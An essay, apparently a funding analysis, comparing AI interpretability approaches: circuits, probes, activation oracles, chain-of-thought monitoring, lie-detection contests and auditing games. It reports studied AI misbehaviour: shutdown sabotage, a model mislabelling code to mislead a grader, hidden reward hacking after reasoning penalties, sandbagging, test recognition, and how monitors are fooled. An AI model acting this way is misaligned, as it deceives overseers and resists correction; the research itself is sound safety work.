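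Shah nevertheless likes most of the research and wants it in the portfolio, because it is especially likely to give people new abilities and to apply to future systems unlike today's. The bracket circuit was useful even though nobody understood the rest of the model. A funder who accepts Shah's objection can therefore still pay for partial explanations, provided that they predict something nobody has yet observed.

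### What patient money would buy

A one-year grant is enough to improve a method for finding circuits or to study one behaviour with existing tools. It is poorly suited to Gao's programme, because researchers must train and study each readable model before they know how to build the next, and it may take several years to reach a model that does anything worrying. Researchers who need a striking paper to renew their funding also have an incentive to explain a new behaviour loosely instead of an old one rigorously. A funder can remove that incentive by promising to count a stricter test of a known circuit as success.

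One reader of Gao's essay suggested calling an approach "promising" if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Such help increases the value of early work on the basic units used to describe what a model does. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of good units is the main obstacle to automated interpretability. If so, AI agents could multiply the value of a sparse model or a parameter decomposition, but would gain much less from more unreadable graphs.

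A reasonable first commitment would be $5 million over five years, the top of Open Philanthropy's usual range in 2025. At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, four researchers would cost $4 million, leaving $1 million for computing. A sparse model costs 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as an ordinary model of equal ability, so the grant would not pay for a readable GPT-3. The group would have to work with small models, bridges to narrow parts of larger ones, and parameter decomposition. OpenAI has released its sparse models and circuits, so an outside group would not have to start from nothing. Open Philanthropy doubted in 2025 that it could judge proposals for more transparent architectures, so the group should agree in advance on a test that outsiders can check.

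The funder could review the work after two years and again after four. Before each review, the researchers would publish predictions of errors that ordinary models will make, based on circuits found in sparse, readable models, and an outside team would run the ordinary models to check them. The funder should continue funding the work if the predictions beat those of a team that has only chat access and stay accurate as the models grow. It should stop if circuits grow as fast as the models do, or if findings from sparse models no longer hold for ordinary ones.

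Causal abstraction needs less money but just as much patience from funders. Few people work on it, and since DARPA is already asking for practical causal tests, a philanthropist would add more by funding the theory behind them. Researchers argued for years about how complex a probe could be before it stopped revealing anything about the model, and Sutter and colleagues say they never settled the question. A funder could guarantee two or three theorists five years of funding to work on the same question for causal abstraction, and make a smaller grant to keep MIB running and add random-model controls.

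## The case for funding methods that do not need a mechanism

A funder who makes a five-year grant for circuits research waits a long time for an explanation that may cover only small models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thinks funders have waited long enough. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that attempts to reverse-engineer models from their neurons and circuits have taken more than a decade of work and millions of dollars, with "roughly nonexistent" returns.

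They describe five methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Feature visualisation generates pictures that strongly activate one neuron, but the pictures are often too strange to interpret. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, yet one popular kind barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. A neuron in the language model BERT fitted a clear pattern on one dataset and a different pattern on another. A DeepMind team spent months locating the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, but their account held up less well when they slightly changed the task's format. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the fifth method, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

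Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute this record to complexity. In a complex system, many weak interactions produce patterns that no single part displays. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out nearly everything. It will tend to omit the unusual cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott would start instead with patterns of activity across many neurons. They favour representation engineering, which identifies such a pattern for a property like honesty and then strengthens or suppresses it. Hendrycks helped develop this method, so the essay partly argues for Hendrycks's own research.

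I find the point about unusual cases persuasive, but it counts against top-down methods too. A probe for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit, and it can fail on inputs unlike its training examples. The comparison with weather doesn't quite support giving up on mechanisms either. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their computer models still calculate how air moves from one region to the next, which is a mechanism on a larger scale. The essay also doesn't compare what each approach has achieved per dollar. Its fairly moderate conclusion is that funders should scale mechanistic work down and base the attention it gets on its track record.

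### What Potts concedes

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Chris Potts (August 2025) defends the field against six sceptical positions, without naming Hendrycks. One is that models are too complex to understand. Potts replies that models are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand.

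Potts also argues that interpretability has already improved models. For example, researchers studied how transformers keep track of word order, found the limits of the early scheme and designed better ones, which helped today's models handle very long texts. This example counts as interpretability only if the term includes any careful study of how a network learns and behaves. On that definition, it is a good reason to fund analysis, but it doesn't favour circuits over probes.

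On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour. Informal analysis then found the causes, and changes to training and standing instructions fixed the problem. As far as the public knows, nobody had to identify a circuit inside the model. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, but would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will start to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Potts and Hendrycks therefore disagree more about what to prepare for than about what to use today. A funder who expects behavioural tests to keep working for decades should side with Hendrycks.

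### The tools and their costs

| Method | Access needed | Main work to set it up | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Chat | Designing realistic situations | One run of the model |
| Reading the chain of thought | Written reasoning | Instructing a second model to read it | One reading |
| Probe | Activations | Labelling examples | A few thousand multiplications |
| Activation oracle | Weights and activations | Training one copy of the model | A short written answer |
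| Natural language autoencoder | Weights and activations | Training two copies together | Up to 500 tokens for each activation |

Probes are the cheapest to run, but someone has to decide in advance what to look for. Reading the chain of thought takes less preparation. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, reports that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it exploiting loopholes in coding tasks. This worked far better than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

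An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to take in activations and answer questions about them in words. The computing for this training can cost very little. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 million training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or less than two hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. At $3 an hour that is about $5, so nearly all the cost is researchers' time and writing good training questions.

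Natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a model describes an activation and another rebuilds it from the description, take more compute. To check one transcript for signs that Claude suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 tokens, which can require generating up to 25,000 tokens of explanation. That is practical for an audit before release but not for every conversation a company handles.

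### How often the descriptions are wrong

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. But oracles also make things up. Bauer and colleagues tested one on a model with a secret word, and a single answer named the right word only 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer. That is good enough for generating leads, but of little use to someone who needs an answer about one particular case.

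An oracle's answer can also mislead when it is right. Given an activation from "What day is three days after Friday?", an oracle might reconstruct the question and work out the answer itself. It would then answer "Monday" even if the model had not yet done so. Bauer and colleagues built a benchmark meant to exclude such questions, and their new training recipe raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. But the oracles they trained for narrow tasks never beat a simple linear probe. They also acknowledge that in many settings a researcher could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

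Oracles do better when the answer is spread over a long stretch of reasoning. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50 tokens. The second score beat the black-box baseline, in which they gave the model the full text and asked it the same question.

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question, so they give the describing model less of a cue to guess from. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report false claims about the input text "at a substantial rate", and more training did not reduce that rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Researchers can check only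 the claims about the text this way, because they can't look up what the model was thinking.

The descriptions have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one transcript, Russian appeared in the descriptions before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the first plausible clue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. Separately, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a label to its code saying it had used none. According to the descriptions, the model was treating the label as a way to mislead a grader, and nothing in its written output mentioned this. This second discovery is close to the safety success Potts could not find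 in 2025, though it comes from the company that built both the model and the method.

Sometimes a cheap method and a mechanistic one work best together. When a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The cheap method's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then confirmed this with an attribution graph. A funder who paid only for the descriptions would have had one fewer way to check this explanation.

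Bauer and colleagues hope that these methods will improve along with the language models they are built from, and there is a little evidence for this. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better than those for two smaller Claude models on four of five evaluations, but the three autoencoders had different training budgets, so the comparison is only rough.

### The shutdown experiments

A behavioural test can show that a model did something alarming without showing why. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the problems. Many people took this as a sign that the models had a drive to survive.

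Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated failures to comply with a shutdown message without looking at any activations. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment and read its reasoning just after the message. In one version, they had warned the model that it might receive such a message and must comply. Whenever it still didn't comply immediately, it reasoned that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. The team suspected that the model didn't know which instruction took priority, so they changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

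| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same priority, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* counts any action other than compliance as a failure, including trying to submit answers early or looking around the file system, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The new instructions also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes stopped acting, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time under the same clarified instructions.

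The whole study took about 8,000 runs, which would cost around $800 at an assumed 10,000 tokens a run and $10 per million tokens. Few questions about a circuit cost so little to investigate. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, from the training organisation BlueDot, describes how a participant in one of its courses set out to replicate Palisade's experiment in a single week.

The study showed that confusion about priorities could account for the resistance to shutdown in this environment, so the environment is poor evidence of a survival drive. Google DeepMind did not rule out a mild preference for survival. One reader objected that a model which resists shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning in the way people worry about, because staying on helps with almost any goal. On this view, a clearer prompt fixes one instance but leaves the reasoning intact. One of the researchers replied that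 wanting to finish the task at hand is different from a general tendency to stay on. Wanting to finish the task is enough to explain the results, though they don't rule out the general tendency.

Clear instructions have not always worked, either. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports some resistance even when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts and found them less effective than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) later reported more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Since behaviour depends so heavily on wording, a developer can't assume that a prompt that worked in one test will work in another.

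### What happened in the Gemini 4 Argon training run

Google DeepMind could diagnose the problem because Gemini wrote down its reasons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that made a model less likely to write down its reasons. Google had penalised the model for taking shortcuts, that is, earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and the penalty accidentally affected its written reasoning too.

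*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from a small run that was not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in line with the signs to 126. It would have mentioned 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so the number of hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone reading its reasoning would have seen a slight improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly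 and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other companies may be tempted to train on a model's reasoning deliberately, because the OpenAI paper found that rewarding reasoning that looks good to a monitor can make a model more capable and better behaved, as long as the training pressure is low. Less obvious pressures may also do damage. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* mentions a 2026 result from UK AISI in which a common penalty for drifting too far from earlier behaviour made a model's written reasoning unfaithful. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

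A funder who backs several of these methods may therefore be less diversified than they appear. Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut that the reasoning mentions and no others, so that by the end of Google's run it misses 36.4% of shortcuts. Adding a probe that independently misses 20% would cut the share that both miss to about 7%, while adding a second monitor that reads the same text might not cut it at all.

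Methods that read activations are less vulnerable to this accident, but training could make them unreliable too. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, warns that rewarding a model when the descriptions of its activations look harmless would encourage it to satisfy the reader. All these methods would then work only as long as nobody trains the model to pass them, even by accident.

Behavioural tests have a related problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude suspected a test, whether or not it said so, in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned the suspicion in writing. According to Dubach, the rate was 26% on a set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations. In a test that tempted Claude to blackmail an engineer,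 however, suspicion appeared more often in Claude's written reasoning than in the autoencoder's descriptions, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

### Would companies pay anyway?

Companies already pay for much of this work because they need it to release their products. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes how the company used the method on its own models, and Anthropic has released the code and trained versions for several open models. OpenAI and Google study their models' written reasoning. A philanthropist who funds a slightly better probe for detecting harmful requests is probably funding something a company would have built anyway.

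Outside money does more when it pays for independent checks, which companies have little reason to fund. Palisade ran the same test on several companies' models. Bauer and colleagues studied the errors of oracles through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that paid for their time and computing. Outside funders can easily afford this kind of checking, since 100,000 shutdown trials would cost about $10,000 to run at the prices assumed above.

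The most useful grant would pay researchers to recreate Google's accident deliberately on open models. They would apply the penalty to the written reasoning at several strengths, then measure how many shortcuts a probe, an activation oracle and an autoencoder still catch as the reasoning mentions fewer of them. They should also train some copies against the probe to see whether the other methods still work. The project would cost about $300,000, including one researcher for a year and $100,000 of computing. If the methods fail at different points, a funder can support several as separate bets. If they fail together, more of the money should go to circuit and causal work, which might explain how a model hides a shortcut.

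## The case for funding problems and letting methods compete

An experiment that recreated Google's training accident would test a probe, an activation oracle and an autoencoder against each other on one problem. Some researchers think funders should pay for most interpretability work this way. A funder would name a problem and a way to measure progress on it, then support whichever methods worked, without deciding in advance whether dictionaries or circuits deserve the money.

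### Choosing the problem first

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had previously aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, endorsed this view in December 2025. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's researchers now start from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as getting future models to behave during tests as they would outside them, and pick a proxy task for it. Success on a good proxy would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

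They then try the simplest methods, such as rewriting the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering or training a probe, and develop something new only if these fail. The shutdown study followed this procedure and stopped once reading Gemini's reasoning and clarifying its instructions had worked. The team's earlier research on SAEs did not follow it. Nanda spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve reconstruction scores and reports learning little from it, because nobody knew how useful a better score was.

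The procedure leaves some room for curiosity. Researchers can choose a promising setting, such as the transcripts from Gemini 3's training, and investigate whatever looks strange. After about two weeks, they stop and look for a task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or another problem. The team allows more time for work with slow experiments, such as designing new architectures.

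By the time of a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda had already gone from seeing a small chance that interpretability would be enormously important to seeing a high chance that it would be moderately important. Nanda thinks no method will guarantee safety, so developers need several imperfect safeguards.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Nanda's leading example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic could not easily fix this by making the tests more realistic, because the model could recognise text written by another language model.

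Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering instead. They took the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. This gave a direction *v* for "this is a test". They then reran the tests, replacing each activation *h* with *h* − *cv*, where *c* sets the strength of the change. Measured misbehaviour rose to roughly 8% of runs. Directions taken from SAEs did no better, although researchers had hoped SAEs would supply cleaner directions for this kind of job.

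One possible flaw is that *v* also contains something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Nanda's team considers this unlikely. The team also regards today's alignment tests as highly contrived, so the 8% does not estimate how often the model misbehaves with real users.

The audit solved an urgent problem with very simple tools, which is what pragmatists want. But steering can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested without anyone learning how the model recognises a test. A funder who paid only for successes like this could end up with good tools but few explanations of how models work.

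### How Schmidt Sciences wrote this into a grant call

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for interpretability research on one problem, deceptive behaviour by language models. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years. Applicants could work on detecting deception, steering models away from it, or applying either kind of tool. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform baselines that have no access to a model's weights. It excluded work on SAE training objectives unless applicants also measured the effect on monitoring or steering, and general-purpose auditing techniques unless applicants tied them explicitly to deception. It also welcomed negative results, such as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

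Open Philanthropy had asked for comparisons with a strong black-box baseline in 2025, but only in some of its 21 research areas. Schmidt Sciences applied the standard to its whole programme. But funders must choose projects before anyone knows which tools will perform best, so the rule affects what researchers propose and measure without guaranteeing results.

Naming a problem also favours some methods over others. Schmidt Sciences describes supervised probing as the best current way to detect deception, so probes start with an advantage. Someone who studies how curved representations form during training would have to add an experiment on deception to qualify. Schmidt Sciences set a strict standard for interpretability but partly made up for it with a separate companion call on the science of trustworthy AI, which covers more basic questions, such as why models learn one solution when many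 would fit their training data. Grants under that call can exceed $5 million, and Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in proposals above $1 million.

Schmidt Sciences planned to choose the interpretability projects in summer 2026, but no list of awards appears to be public. The contest it sponsored that summer has produced more evidence.

### What the lie-detection contest found

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes the plan for a blinded contest in which red teams would produce examples of deception and blue teams would have to detect them without knowing in advance what the examples were. Cadenza Labs, a group that studies lie detection, ran the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* offered each red team $10,000 to start, up to $2,000 for computing, and $15,000 more for delivering a dataset that met an agreed specification. According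 to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine teams made datasets and the blue teams competed for $50,000 in prizes. If all nine red teams earned the maximum, the data and prizes together cost $293,000, slightly less than the smallest Schmidt grant.

Blue teams could enter a black-box track, which let them question the suspect model and use a smaller trusted model as a judge. A white-box track also gave them the suspect's activations and output probabilities. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted a belief the model had consistently shown without pressure to lie.

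The ranking score (AUROC), which Smith and colleagues also used for their probes, measures only how reliably a detector scores lies above honest statements. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest statements it clears. The two measures can differ widely. A detector that gives every lie 0.4 and every honest statement 0.1 has a perfect ranking score, but if it flags only statements that score above 0.5, it catches no lies and clears every honest statement, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

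EleutherAI, a research group that entered the contest, published these averages over two validation datasets and three families of models:

| Detector | Uses internals | Ranking score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge model | No | 0.758 | 0.681 |
| Organisers' probe with the highest ranking score | Yes | 0.644 | 0.538 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | No | 0.926 | 0.832 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | Yes | 0.945 | 0.890 |

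A team from Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with ranking scores of about 0.95 without model internals and 0.97 with them. Teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes, so some of these scores may reflect fitting to the validation data. The organisers kept separate test data for the final ranking.

EleutherAI's black-box method worked mostly by checking facts. The judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect's reply, then broke the reply into claims and decided whether it was honest. For the white-box track, EleutherAI added the suspect's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the reply was honest. It used a probe only on transcripts where the suspect had used tools and the judge found no claims to check.

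Access to internals seems to add almost nothing when measured by ranking score, but it cut the balanced-accuracy error from 16.8% to 11.0%, or about a third. Much of that gain probably came from the output probabilities, so we can learn little from it about the case for studying activations. Each of the five linear probes that EleutherAI tested systematically rated lies as more honest than truthful statements on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

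Judges could also do well for the wrong reason. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that one Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, in which the model claimed not to know the answer. Nothing in the replies separated lies from honest admissions, yet three judges got ranking scores of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma would know. This works for trivia because models learn from similar texts, but it wouldn't help a judge discover another model's secret aim. When EleutherAI tried denials that didn't concern outside facts, the judges did no better than chance.

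A contest about factual lies can therefore reward fact-checking when the funder wanted lie detection. One of the two validation datasets was also too easy, since the organisers' judge already achieved a ranking score of 0.961 on it. Nanda's team warns that proxy tasks in general can have the same problem. A detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss every careful deception.

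### Auditing games and AuditBench

Auditing games are harder than sorting statements into lies and truths, because players have to work out what is wrong with a model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams found the hidden aim. Nanda's team admires the game but points out that players received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so the text searches that worked there might fail on a real hidden aim.

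Jordan and Joseph, two of the researchers who ran a second game, describe a red team that prepared five models, some that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities and others that were harmless decoys. The blue team could not identify the underperformers with black-box access alone. But someone who flipped a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 games, so a game this small can't rank methods reliably. The same people also can't play again once they know the answers.

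Sheshadri and colleagues addressed both problems by replacing the human players with an AI agent. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tools, or more than 11,000 in all.

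The most successful tools change how the investigator prompts the model. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words the investigator chooses. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without a conversation format. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message.

| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
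| User sampling, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. Without it, the same tools added nothing, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. User sampling, a simple trick in which the model has to write the user's message, helped expose one secret behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up the clue.

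Tools that use internals helped mainly with the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Their one clear success was on a model biased against AI regulation, where they raised correct investigations from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. But on the same model, activation oracles reached 14 in 16, and two of the black-box tools reached 15.

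The investigator agents caused some of these failures. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE picked out features for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect that it may narrow as agents improve. AuditBench therefore measures how well a tool works for one particular investigator, and a stronger investigator could change the ranking even if the tools stayed the same.

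### A losing method that won four months later

Probes did badly in another comparison in June 2026. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) trained 13 models to hide something in their answers while discussing it in their written reasoning. One model believed the user was a woman and used feminine grammar when translating her sentences into French, but when asked directly, it claimed to have no information about her gender.

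Two existing detectors, a probe and a classifier that uses output probabilities, had balanced accuracies of about 0.5 on these models, no better than guessing. A new probe scored 0.65, and a language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82. The 0.82 overstates the language model's advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had verified the hidden beliefs by looking for them in the chain of thought. They concluded that no current detector could support confident claims about what a model believes.

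By October a different team had got probes to work in the same setting. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and used it to train larger probes that combine information from several layers and many words. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. With the chain of thought removed, the best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

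A 3% false-alarm rate is still high if lies are rare. Suppose one denial in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 denials, the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies and raise about 3,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would flag actual lies. That may be good enough to choose which transcripts to examine more closely, but not to accuse a model of lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on AI agents that were secretly working on a second task. The best probes had ranking scores of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors, and cost far less to run. But the text monitors in this comparison could read only the agents' actions. The researchers withheld the agents' chain of thought because future models may stop reasoning in readable text. They also left out monitors that blocked too many requests, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

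Whether probes beat the black-box baseline depends partly on whether models will keep reasoning in readable text. A monitor that reads the chain of thought needs no access to weights, so it would count as a baseline under Schmidt Sciences' rule. A funder who expects the chain of thought to become unreliable, as it did in Google's training accident, should allow a weaker baseline. The call for proposals should state which baseline applicants must beat, because the choice can determine which method wins.

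The improvement also shows how misleading one contest can be. A funder who stopped supporting probes in June would have done so just before they started to work. But probes needed only better training data and a larger design, and they had already succeeded on other tasks. Their recovery is weaker evidence for continuing to fund methods that may need ten years, since nobody knows whether those will ever catch up.

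### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

Organisers need to know the right answer to score a contest, so they usually plant the behaviour themselves, which may make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while natural misbehaviour may develop more diffusely. Their own results varied a great deal with the method of planting. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If natural misbehaviour is more like the hard cases, the overall ranking of tools is little help in predicting which would find it.

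Hints can also inflate a method's success. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a small contest in which blue teams had to tell a compromised image-recognition network from a nearly identical clean one. Methods based on attacking the networks identified the compromised one every time, but they used hints from the red team. Other techniques had mixed results.

A further problem with lie detection is that a model trained to say something false may not be lying. It may have come to believe the statement or just be repeating a learned response. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of planted models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. To prove that a model is lying, the organisers first have to establish what it believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. A properly labelled contest can therefore include only lies that someone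 can already detect in at least one setting, and this might exclude the lies that matter most for safety.

Funders could reduce this problem by using faults that nobody planted. Developers sometimes find a fault, trace its cause and fix it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers. Those developers could give blue teams the faulty version and withhold the explanation. This would provide fewer cases than planting faults, and companies would have to agree to share them, but success would be better evidence that a tool works outside the laboratory.

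### One scoreboard or two?

One critic calls the pragmatic approach a trap. Researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work, the critic argues, yet they compete on the same task with people who don't. Only work that beats the baseline survives, and nobody asks any longer whether it taught them anything about the model. The critic thinks that researchers who try to judge their work both by how much it helps them understand the model and by how much it improves a chosen result will end up using only the second measure, so they should commit to one.

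The critic's main example of a flawed method is the natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions are sometimes false, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. Despite these faults, the method helped Anthropic trace the Russian answers. AuditBench supports the critic better, because it gave an SAE that surfaced a true clue about the programming model no credit unless the investigator reached the right conclusion.

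Nanda's team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding. Researchers who think they know how a model works can test this by predicting what will happen when they change part of it, then making the change. The team would be delighted if reverse engineering or singular learning theory produced a complicated method that demonstrably worked. It agrees that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though its members disagree about how much. It expects the field to do too much of this even without encouragement, because many researchers find it the most appealing work.

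This reply covers researchers who can make a prediction soon, but it offers less to Gao and Ngo, who defended work whose use nobody can yet foresee. A two-week limit is reasonable for someone exploring a finished model, but a group that must train a series of readable models will have nothing to enter in a contest for years. It would lose every early round whether or not its idea was sound.

The Sonnet audit complicates the pragmatic case because it is one of the best examples of pragmatic interpretability, yet the people who did it don't follow the whole procedure. According to Nanda's team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful during the research. Lindsey's group explores an interesting behaviour with many tools until it understands it. Nanda's team considers the group unusually successful but doubts that most researchers could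 safely work with so few constraints. A funder could reasonably require a hard test at the end of a project without asking applicants to specify it at the start.

### Paying for more than the winner

Prizes can't support this research by themselves. Thirty teams signed up for *Aletheia's Quest*, but 19 submitted anything. The $50,000 in prize money, split evenly among those 19, would give each about $2,600. EleutherAI put two researchers on the contest for roughly a month, which would cost about $33,000 at $200,000 per person per year. Teams without other funding can't afford to take part, and funded teams are likely to choose methods that can win within weeks. A funder therefore has to pay for the research first and use the contest to judge it.

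Repeating a contest would make it fairer to methods that take longer to develop. Five annual rounds, each costing the same as the first, would total just under $1.5 million, excluding the organisers' time and computing. Each round would need new datasets, and the organisers would rerun the old entries on them. Funders could then see which methods were improving as well as which one was ahead. Judged on improvement as well, probes would have looked much more promising in 2026 than they did in June's results alone.

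The organisers should also score how much each method adds to the best existing detector. A probe that performs worse than a judge model may still catch lies that the judge misses, and a rule that pays only for beating the baseline would exclude it. Since Nanda's team wants several layers of imperfect safeguards, this measure fits its aims better than a single ranking. It would also give researchers who study geometry and circuits a realistic way to compete before their methods can beat the baseline on their own.

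## How much a funder gains by splitting the budget

A funder can judge each grant by how much it raises the chance that at least one approach works. Splitting a budget often raises that chance, but it helps much less when the approaches share an assumption, and it can lower it when the grants are too small to achieve anything.

### Why the investor's argument carries over poorly

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz gave the standard argument for diversification. Suppose two shares have the same expected return, each with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 20 percentage points. If the returns vary independently, buying equal amounts of both shares keeps the expected return the same and cuts the standard deviation to about 14 points. Most investors want this because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help.

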